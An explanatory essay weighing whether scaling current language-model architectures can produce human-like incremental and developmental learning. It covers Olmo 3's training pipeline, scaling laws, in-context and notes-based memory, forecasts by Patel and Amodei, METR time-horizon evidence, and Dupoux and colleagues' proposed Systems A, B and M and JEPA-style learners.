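# Can scaling current architectures produce human-like incremental and developmental learning?

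## How children learn and how large models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Nearly all current ones build on the Transformer, a 2017 network design in which each position in a text can use information directly from earlier positions. Developers train the network once, on trillions of words or pieces of words, then refine its behaviour and release it. After release, its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed. Children, by contrast, keep learning as they act, and what they learn at one age changes what they can learn later.

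Scaling means giving a network more parameters, training data and computation without changing its basic design. It has worked very well so far. Researchers disagree about whether it can also produce incremental learning, in which a learner takes in experience as it arrives and builds on it, and developmental learning, in which abilities emerge in an order, with early ones supporting later ones.

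### One model from first token to release

Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of Olmo 3 along with the finished weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model is therefore a good example of how large models are trained.

Training began with pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Pretraining took about 44 days, for most of that time on 1,024 GPUs. Two shorter stages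 followed with the same objective but different text. The first consisted of 100-billion-token runs on material rich in mathematics, code and question answering. The second used another 100 billion tokens that included long documents, and it extended the amount of text the model can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens.

The team then refined the network by training it to imitate worked answers to about 2.25 million prompts. Other models had written many of these answers. Imitation stopped helping fairly soon, and further training on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made Olmo worse. The same kind of answer helped more when the team paired it with a bad one from a much smaller model and trained the network to prefer the better of the two, on 200,000 prompts.

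In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced attempts at roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. A checking program or a second model scored the attempts, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. If every attempt at a prompt earned the same score, the procedure discarded those attempts because they gave no indication of how to adjust the weights. This was the only stage in which the model learned from data it had generated itself, though people still picked the prompts and wrote the scoring rules.

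The gains were uneven. In the 7-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning raised the score on an instruction-following test from 75.9 to 88.2 but lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 74.6 to 71.6.

Other developers follow much the same order. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 as two rounds of imitation followed by reinforcement, and finds a similar sequence in the Qwen3 reports. For the larger *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek pretrained its main model on 33 trillion tokens, used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make a separate specialist for each domain, and then added a stage in which it trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do.

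Once training ends, the weights are frozen. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the news publication Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Improvement comes from more training. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model had 750 steps of reinforcement learning at its first release, and the later version, Olmo 3.1, is better because engineers resumed the run and took it to 2,300 steps. Nothing users typed between the two releases contributed to the improvement.

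### Learning inside the context window

A model can adapt its behaviour while its weights stay frozen, because everything in its context window, the text or other input it can take into account at once, affects the next token it produces. Given a few examples of an invented notation that was not in its training data, a capable model will often continue in that notation. This is in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in 2020. The examples change the output by altering the network's temporary internal state, not its weights.

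Clearing the context erases the state. The model keeps the general skill of learning a notation from examples, because pretraining stored that skill in the weights, but it loses the notation itself, along with any corrections it had made and shortcuts it had found. Products with a "memory" feature save notes in a separate database and paste the relevant ones back into the context later. The software that does this, together with the tools a model can call, is called the agent harness. It can restore only what was written down, and the model has to reread the notes each time. Longer context windows delay the problem. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens, about fifteen times as many as Olmo 3.

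Whether a change in a model's behaviour within a session counts as learning depends partly on how learning is defined, and much of the public argument is about that definition. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*". This is true of the weights, but it is too strong as a description of behaviour within a session, where a model can become able to do things it could not do at the start.

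### The scaling law and its limits

The case for scale rests on an unusually regular curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 Transformers, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a single formula to their final losses:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants in the original scaling formula have been superseded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the printed formula did not fit them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published version made the fit worse.

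| Symbol | Meaning | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Average next-token loss at the end of pretraining | | |
| N | Number of parameters | | |
| D | Number of training tokens | | |
| E | Loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A, α | Size of the penalty for a finite model, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 406.4, 0.34 | 482, 0.35 |
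| B, β | Size of the penalty for finite data, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,085, 0.37 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, before rounding, the model-size penalty is about 0.08 and the data penalty is slightly less, for a total loss of about 1.97. Doubling the parameters cuts the model-size penalty by roughly a fifth, and doubling the data cuts the data penalty by about the same fraction. Further doublings keep lowering the loss, but each lowers it by less than the one before, and no amount of parameters or data brings it below E.

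In 2022, Chinchilla showed the practical value of balancing model size and training data. It used about 20 tokens per parameter and beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had seen far less text. Developers have since moved to much higher ratios. Olmo 3's is about 170, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 at roughly 1,900. Simply adding the penalties for limited size and limited data predicts loss least accurately in lopsided cases like these. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the two penalties together to a fitted power, so that size and data interact. On the paper's own set of training runs, this cut the error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, though on a second set it barely helped (2.5% to 2.3%). Researchers are still revising the exact formula, but nobody in this dispute doubts that loss falls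 smoothly with scale.

In the scaling law, L measures how well a model predicts text from the same distribution as its training data, and D counts training tokens regardless of their order. The formula has no term for anything that happens after training ends, so it doesn't predict how quickly a finished model will learn an unfamiliar task. Two models with losses of 1.97 and 1.90 might differ greatly in that respect, or hardly at all.

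Loss does not always predict ordinary test scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss tracks capability well as long as the pretraining data stays the same. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing results and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. The scaling curve also depends on the network's design, and a better design can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with recurrent ones, which carry a compact running summary of the text, and kept the training largely the same. The new model matched the old one's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens.

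### Five properties of human learning

Answering the question requires a standard for "human-like" learning, and five properties of human learning can serve as one. Research on child development offers a finding relevant to each property, though the connection is firmer for some than for others. All of these findings appear in the review by Dupoux and colleagues.

Retention is keeping what one has learned while learning something else. Newborns can tell apart speech sounds from many languages. Between six and twelve months, they get better at distinguishing the sounds of the language around them and worse at distinguishing those of other languages, as Werker and Tees showed in 1984. Children do lose abilities, then, but they lose them gradually and lose the ones they have no use for. Networks that continue training face a harsher problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which they sharply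 lose earlier abilities. Their ability to learn anything new can also decline, which is called loss of plasticity.

In cumulative transfer, earlier learning makes later learning faster or better. Infants roll and crawl before they stand, and they take wobbly steps before they walk with a mature gait. We would expect this order if each stage helped infants learn the next, but physical maturation on a fixed timetable would also produce it.

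Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. At six months infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, and by nine months they have specialised in human faces, so less than a year of visual experience is enough for this specialisation. Comparing this with Olmo's trillions of training tokens can easily mislead, because the units differ and evolution has shaped the infant's starting point, while nothing comparable has shaped a freshly initialised network.

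Children also choose their experience. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, or watch another child and copy either that child's goal or gesture, depending on the situation. People made every such choice for Olmo in advance, deciding which text it would train on, in what order, and when it would switch from learning by imitation to learning from reward.

The last property is grounding in perception and action. Infants show surprise at physically impossible events, which suggests that they have expectations about objects as well as words. Action matters just as early. Babies' first vocal experiments do not resemble the speech they hear and occur even in children with hearing loss, so copying cannot fully explain them. A text model learns from descriptions of the world without acting in it.

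### Three answers to the question

Some researchers think scaling alone can produce human-like learning. Nathan Lambert, a contributor to Olmo 3, wrote that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" and that the result will be indistinguishable from human learning. On this view, a large enough network with a long enough context will adapt so well within that context that its frozen weights won't matter.

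A second camp would keep the current networks and add ways for them to learn. Low-rank adaptation, an existing technique, attaches small trainable layers to a frozen model. Google's Titans design pairs a fixed core network with a small memory module that updates its own weights during use. DeepSeek's developers call their million-token context a foundation for exploring "online learning", which suggests that they too don't consider a long context enough on its own.

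Dupoux and colleagues argue for a new architecture that would combine learning from observation with learning from action, use a controller to decide when to do each, and keep learning while in use. Their main argument against relying on more data is that real life always contains rare cases and keeps changing, so no training set, however large, can cover it. A defender of scale can reasonably reply that in-context learning exists to handle what the training set lacked. The strength of that reply depends on how good in-context learning gets, which can be measured.

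"New architecture" here must mean a new way of learning. Olmo Hybrid has a new network design, but its weights stop changing on release, like those of other models, so its success doesn't support the third answer. Titans is close to the border between the second and third answers, and people disagree about which one it belongs to.

The three camps would predict different results if a system worked at one firm for a year. The first expects a larger model with frozen weights, using notes and a long context window, to improve as much as a good new employee would. The second expects that model to stop improving unless its experience is written into a lasting memory or into its weights. The third expects it to stop improving even then.

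Exam scores cannot establish whether a model learns incrementally, as children do. The finished Olmo 3.1 scores 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, where its predecessor Olmo 2 scored 0.9, but both models took the test with frozen weights. The improvement came from engineers' work, new data and new training runs, including reinforcement learning with a particular focus on mathematics. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, Olmo 3.1 scores lower than its predecessor, 30.9 against 37.2. High mathematics scores also don't show how a model would do on BabyVision, a benchmark of early visual abilities.

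A model that learns little after release can still be important. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models stuck at about their current level, with no continual learning, would still transform the world, and he may well be right. But usefulness doesn't show whether a system learns. To find that out, researchers have to test it with and without access to its past experience and subtract the second score from the first. This gain can differ completely between two models with identical exam scores.

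## The case for building on current models

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives one of the clearest short statements of the case for scaling in his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He then disputes it, as he doubts that scaling alone will produce a human-like learner.

### Why scale might be enough

Proponents concede that training is wasteful. Patel reckons that during training, models are about a millionth as sample efficient as people. But a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of user sessions. If the trained model learns quickly within each session, its users have little reason to care that training took trillions of tokens.

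Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks the comparison with a child's learning is misleading. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that pretraining belongs somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime, because evolution has not prepared a network to learn as it has a brain. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He admits it is a puzzle that models need so much data, but guesses that it doesn't matter.

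Reinforcement learning should make the model learn quickly within a session. Developers build thousands of practice environments, such as a software project with a missing feature, where a program can check the result. They hope that enough practice will teach the model habits that carry over to any job, like noticing an error and trying another approach. Amodei compares this to the development of early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and did badly on other kinds of text, but later models trained on broader data generalized better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model of the GPT-2 period would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as it spreads from mathematics competitions to code and then to other work.

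Another argument is that a model could learn a job within its context window. Employers often say a new hire takes six months to become useful, and Patel asks, on behalf of the scaling camp, why those six months of experience couldn't fit in the window. Amodei says a million tokens is already days or weeks of human reading, and that lengthening the window further is an engineering problem that doesn't require a research breakthrough.

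Very long contexts are a big engineering problem, though. For every token in its context, a Transformer stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, which it uses to process later tokens. Patel puts the cache for Llama 3 70B, an older open model, at 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. A hundred million, the upper figure Patel suggested to Amodei for six months of work, would take 32 terabytes for a single user. Newer designs compress the cache, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. Models also have to use what they store, and people report that they get worse on very long inputs. Amodei's explanation is that developers may train models on shorter contexts than they later sell.

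The last argument is historical. Larger models overcame problems in language processing that researchers once called fundamental, so perhaps they will also overcome poor sample efficiency and the lack of continual learning. Amodei has held a version of this view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed seven things that matter, including raw computation, the quantity and breadth of data, and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. He thought clever methods matter much less. Results since then have favored his view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

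The historical analogy is imperfect, however. Next-token prediction penalises a network for misreading a pronoun or mistranslating a sentence, so more training on that objective directly targeted those errors. Nothing in pretraining penalises a model for forgetting what it worked out days earlier. Scale could still help indirectly, through longer contexts and better use of them, but the earlier successes are weaker evidence for that.

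Reinforcement learning is also expensive. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* quotes Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that it gives "a relatively small amount of learning" for the computation it uses. If it already takes up half of a training run, making it ten times larger would make the whole run five and a half times larger. Proponents of scaling therefore need the gains from reinforcement learning to spread widely across domains, because training for each domain separately would be prohibitively expensive.

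### Work that happens only once

Patel would keep the current networks, but he disputes that training before release can supply all the skills a worker needs. His argument starts from a puzzle. Models have improved more slowly at operating a computer than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether a computer task succeeded, such as whether an order went through.

He answers that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run the same situation repeatedly from an identical start. The kind of reinforcement learning used to train Olmo 3 compares several attempts at the same prompt. This is simple with code, because a thousand agents can each get a copy of the same project. But Amazon would notice and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, so developers have to build imitations of Gmail, Slack and other applications, which so far takes a lot of human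 labour.

Computer use may not remain a good example for long. Amodei said in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. Patel himself expects rapid progress once coding models can build the imitations.

The argument is much stronger for things nobody can simulate in a data centre, like building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The outcome may take years, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered. People who get good at such work do so by learning a great deal from a few ambiguous episodes, which training by gradient updates does badly.

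Defenders of scale reply that practice on replayable tasks will generalise to the rest. Patel thinks Amodei's remark about context lengths counts against them. If training on short contexts doesn't prepare a model for long ones, he asks why office exercises would prepare it to found a business. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because trouble with inputs longer than any in training is a much narrower fault than an inability to carry skill from one occupation to another. Amodei says he already sees substantial generalisation from checkable to uncheckable tasks, though this is the part of his forecast he is least sure of. He still has some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars and writing a novel.

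Patel also complains that a model can become brilliant at a job over a long session, then lose that skill when the context ends. This would be a problem even if models generalised extremely well. He estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computation goes on serving users and that almost none of it improves the model, even though real use reveals the mistakes that matter. He compares the models to a gifted graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

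Some products do learn from use, but narrowly. Cursor, a code editor, has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, and the company keeps training it on which suggestions people accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, all for the same skill. One firm's way of doing things would provide far too little data for that method. A model can learn from a single session in context, but current methods need vastly more examples to train the same lesson into its weights. Patel therefore regards continual learning and sample efficiency as closely tied problems.

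Patel suggests ways around this, such as training the base model to match the predictions of a copy that still has the whole session in its context. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up and absorb what it had learned. This would not require a new kind of network, so he belongs to the second camp.

### Notes in place of new weights

Supporters of scaling propose that models write down the lessons they would otherwise lose. At the end of a task, the model writes a few short reminders that the agent harness will always load, such as the client's preferred language or a file's location, and longer documents that it can open when needed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) observes that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context in this way.

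Suppose a model with a million-token context window keeps half of it free for the current task and adds 5,000 tokens of notes to the other half each working day. That half would last 100 working days, or about five months. By then the developer has probably released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. Developers could also train a model to take good notes by scoring how well a second copy performs when it starts with only the first copy's notes. This would add a penalty for forgetting, which the training objective now lacks.

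*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* defends the idea with a comparison to flight. Engineers built aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings. Similarly, brains store experience by changing their connections, but a machine may not have to.

Patel doesn't believe that written notes can replace practice. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagines teaching the saxophone by having a student try once, write notes and leave. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries, and the process repeats. Patel says no student will play well on a first attempt, however many came before.

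This seems right for skills that people can't put into words, but it describes a lot of office work poorly. A frontier model starting at an accounting firm already has knowledge of accounting but lacks information about the firm. A fairer comparison would be an experienced saxophonist reading a departing colleague's notes about the band. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz thought that memory features, small trainable add-ons and occasional fine-tuning could teach a model someone's preferences but wouldn't allow radical changes.

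How much notes can help depends on how much of a job is recorded in writing. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it can read the code. Patel replied that programming is a special case, since the codebase serves as an external memory. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and much of what they learn exists only in their heads. Amodei thought a model could recover it by studying past edits, reading viewers' comments and asking the staff questions. He may be right, but this is a prediction about a job nobody has yet given to a model, whereas Claude already does the coding work.

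### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

Anthropic's staff have been the most prominent optimists. In August 2025, as Transformer reported, Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". In his February interview with Patel, Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two. Asked when an AI with six months on the job would be as good as a human video editor with the same experience, he guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds.

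With only weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong on any ordinary reading. No leading developer has publicly shown a general-purpose model that keeps improving at a job by learning from it after release. In August, Patel still wrote of such models as a future development. Published work on changing the weights is at an early stage. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a November preprint in which a model edited some of its own weights and raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8% at best. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

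Companies still improve their models mainly by making new ones, and they now do it quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October. A company could have something better that it hasn't disclosed.

Douglas's word "satisfying" is also open to interpretation. Amodei named longer context as one way to solve continual learning, and someone who accepts that definition could argue that good notes and a million-token window have already partly solved it. Amodei's own forecast runs until early 2028.

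### How much can a model do without learning on the job?

Amodei goes further than either forecast and suggests that continual learning may not be needed. He told Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center". If he is right, a model could do most of what people want from it even if it falls well short of human-like learning.

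The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

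p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. A horizon of four hours means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

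Horizons have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam recounts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. None of this growth required a model that updates its weights while working. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that proof-checking software can read. But mathematical proof is about as grindable as work gets, so on Patel's argument we would expect success there first.

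The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

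Agents do less well on work inside AI companies than METR's benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's benchmark to current models gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

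These shortfalls may have causes other than a lack of on-the-job learning, since real tasks are also messier and worse specified than test tasks. The models can still be useful despite them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent acceleration in the company's AI R&D to AI. According to the estimate reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. People remained in charge and used the models mostly as assistants, so human colleagues could supply whatever the models had failed to retain. Outsiders can't check METR's assessment closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

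The models look weakest at judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Patel's account predicts this pattern, since a developer can't easily grade such work thousands of times. The pattern doesn't prove him right, because models could be bad at judgement for other reasons.

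Time horizons also don't measure learning on the job, and this limit matters more here than any statistical correction. METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be as much as ten times faster. Models are in effect compared with a capable new hire on the first day, who has not yet benefited from learning on the job. Each task also stands alone, so a model gets no credit for doing the fiftieth one better than the first. A model could match the new hire on every task and still be no better at the job six months later.

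## The case for a different kind of learner

Researchers in the third camp attribute models' lack of improvement on the job to the fact that engineers, rather than the models, choose the data and training methods, as they did for Olmo 3. Dupoux and colleagues describe learning in current AI as "outsourced" to human experts, and they propose a design that would automate most of the experts' work.

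### Systems A, B and M

System A learns by observation. It takes a piece of experience, hides or alters part of it, and learns to predict the target from what remains:

θ* = arg min E[ L( f_θ(x_in), x_tar ) ]

Here x_in is what the network receives, x_tar is the target, f_θ is the network with weights θ, L is the penalty for a wrong prediction and E is the average over the data. Olmo 3's pretraining fits this formula, with the preceding text as x_in and the next token as x_tar. Dupoux and colleagues put infants' early learning of faces and speech sounds in the same category. Observation works well with huge amounts of data, but a system that only observes can't choose what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. A child who only sees a lamp come on whenever someone enters the room can't tell whether the person or a sensor turns it on.

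System B learns by acting. It searches for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

At step t, the learner is in state s_t and takes action a_t. The reward is r, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The paper's main example from childhood is learning to walk. Learning by acting can produce solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually takes an enormous number of attempts, and someone has to specify the reward. A robot or animated figure may have 200 to 300 independent ways to move, which is far too many to explore blindly.

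Each system can supply what the other lacks. System A can compress camera images into a short description of the situation, group small movements into skills and predict the result of an action, which lets System B plan instead of guessing. In one experiment the paper cites, an agent that learned Atari games from compressed images did as well as one that received hand-coded descriptions of the game. System A's prediction errors can also serve as a reward for curiosity, drawing System B towards things the learner doesn't yet understand. In return, System B gathers better data, sometimes deliberately, by turning the head, picking something up or, in the child's case, flipping the switch to find out about the lamp, and sometimes as a by-product of pursuing a goal.

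System M controls the other two, a job that engineers do for today's language models. It processes only a few summary signals, not images or motor commands. These signals show how large the prediction errors are, whether a built-in detector has picked up a face or a steep drop, and how tired or hurt the body is. Depending on the signals, System M connects Systems A and B to the senses, to the muscles, to each other or to a store of past episodes, and it switches their learning on and off.

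In the proposal, System M's own rule never changes during the learner's life. This "may seem a bit extreme", according to a footnote, since people pick up new ways of learning at school. The proposed answer is that a fixed rule can still give Systems A and B a teacher's words or an imagined event to learn from.

### One toddler and one toy

Suppose a two-year-old sees a box with a lever that makes a figure pop up. Her older brother presses the lever and shouts. System A had predicted that the box would stay still, so its prediction error jumps. System M responds by keeping her eyes on the box and increasing learning in System A. After a few repetitions, she expects the figure when her brother reaches for the box, but she can't yet tell whether the lever or the shout makes it appear.

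System M then switches her from watching to acting. She has to translate what her brother did into movements of her own smaller hands, which she sees from a different angle. The paper calls this the retargeting problem. She can copy his gesture or try to get the same result in her own way. She slaps the lid and nothing happens. She leans on the lever with both hands and the figure comes up. System B makes that action more likely in future, and System A gets an example of the lever working without the shout, which it could not get by watching.

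If her father catches her eye and shows her how to push the figure back down, System M's detector for social attention gives that one event extra weight. Once her predictions stop improving, the curiosity reward stops and she wanders off. During her nap, System M disconnects the senses and muscles and replays the episode from memory so that both systems can keep learning from it.

Dupoux and colleagues cite research on children or other animals for the main steps in this account, but nobody has built a machine that does all of them.

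### An outer loop that imitates evolution

Such a learner would be hard to start. System A needs the data that System B gathers, System B needs System A's perception, and System M needs trustworthy error signals from both. Animals avoid this problem because evolution gives them a working nervous system at birth. The paper proposes to imitate evolution with one optimisation inside another:

- At birth: (A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)
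- During life: (Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)
- Across generations: choose φ to minimise 𝓛(A₀…A_K, B₀…B_K)

The parameters φ act as a genome and determine all three systems at birth. During the learner's life, Systems A and B change through contact with the environment, Env, while M stays the same. When the life ends, a fitness function 𝓛 scores all of it (lower is better), and the outer loop adjusts φ. Because the score covers the whole life, the loop can favour a φ that produces a learner that starts clumsy but learns fast. People would still write the fitness function and build the environments, so they would keep a good deal of control over what the system learns.

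The computation required would be enormous. A whole life gives the outer loop only one data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives, each with millions of learning steps, for a total of at least a trillion steps. The simulator would also have to be realistic and run much faster than real time. They suggest starting with simple environments and making them more varied and less predictable over the generations, but researchers have mostly studied two-level problems of this kind in fairly simple settings.

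| Part of the design | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Networks that learn from text, images and video | A way for them to choose their own data |
| System B | Agents that learn games and simulated movement | Learning from few attempts in open-ended settings |
| A and B together | MuZero and Dreamer, which plan with a learned model of a game; robots that build on pretrained vision and language models | Switching between watching and acting without a recipe from engineers |
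| System M | Separate programs that pick informative examples, replay surprising memories or choose when to plan | One controller that does all of this |
| Outer loop | Small searches over starting weights, network designs and training orders | A search over complete learners |

Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that little of this exists. They call System M a "blueprint" and think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are "probably decades away". They suggest fair tests, which could also be used on language models, such as counting the attempts a system needs to learn a new video game, or the hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

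The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Engineers do make these choices for current models, but a language model with the right tools could also select data and start training runs, without a different architecture. Defenders of scale could also argue that pretraining already serves as their outer loop, since Amodei likens it partly to evolution. But pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next token, whereas the proposed outer loop would reward it for how well it learns over a lifetime. The two objectives might produce the same abilities, but nobody has run the second at a scale that would show whether they do.

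### Predicting representations instead of pixels

System A needs something to predict, and LeCun has long argued that pixels and words are the wrong choice. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) as part of the answer.

Consider a video of a car on a street lined with trees. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next frame must use much of its capacity on leaves and reflections, which it can't predict well and which hardly matter to a driver. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of the next frame. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives the procedure in four steps:

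z_x = f(x), z_y = f(y), ẑ_y = g(z_x, c), loss = d(ẑ_y, z_y)

The encoder f turns the visible part x and the hidden part y into representations z_x and z_y. The predictor g estimates z_y from z_x and extra information c, such as where the hidden part is, and d measures how far the estimate is from z_y. Since the network never has to reproduce the leaves, f can omit them.

It can also leave out too much. If f gave every input the same representation, the predictions would be perfect but useless, a failure known as collapse. Developers reduce this risk by computing the target z_y with a second copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow the first copy's.

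Meta's *I-JEPA* (2023) introduced the first model of this kind, which learned from images. V-JEPA applied the idea to video, and later versions have had some success with intuitive physics and robot control. Startup funding has followed. Transformer reports that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to build models that predict the effects of actions in general, including in office work.

The idea has good theoretical support, within limits. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives, matching representations and reconstructing the input, in linear models, which can be solved exactly. Both objectives use altered copies of the data, with added noise for example, and the alterations teach the model what to ignore. Matching representations worked with less carefully chosen alterations than reconstruction when the irrelevant detail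 was large, but needed more carefully chosen ones when it was small. In tests on images, methods that match representations withstood severe corruption much better than one that reconstructs pixels, which agrees with the first half of this result. In the linear models, even unlimited data could not make up for badly chosen alterations under either objective.

Language is a harder case for LeCun's approach. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, point out that a sentence often has several good continuations, while the standard JEPA must predict a single point. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely to complete "She ordered a cup of", and the encoder places them at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is (0.5, 0.5), which represents neither drink and still has an error of 0.5. The encoder can remove that error by moving tea and coffee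 to the same point, but then the model can no longer tell them apart. A language model avoids this problem because it can give each word a probability of one half.

To test this, Dinh and Vo trained one JEPA on 100,000 images and another on 100,000 sentences. The text model's representations collapsed and were of little use for other tasks. This happened with five separate samples of text. The image model's representations didn't collapse. The runs were small, and Dinh and Vo chose a training schedule that slowed the collapse enough to observe it. They don't claim that every form of representation prediction must fail on language.

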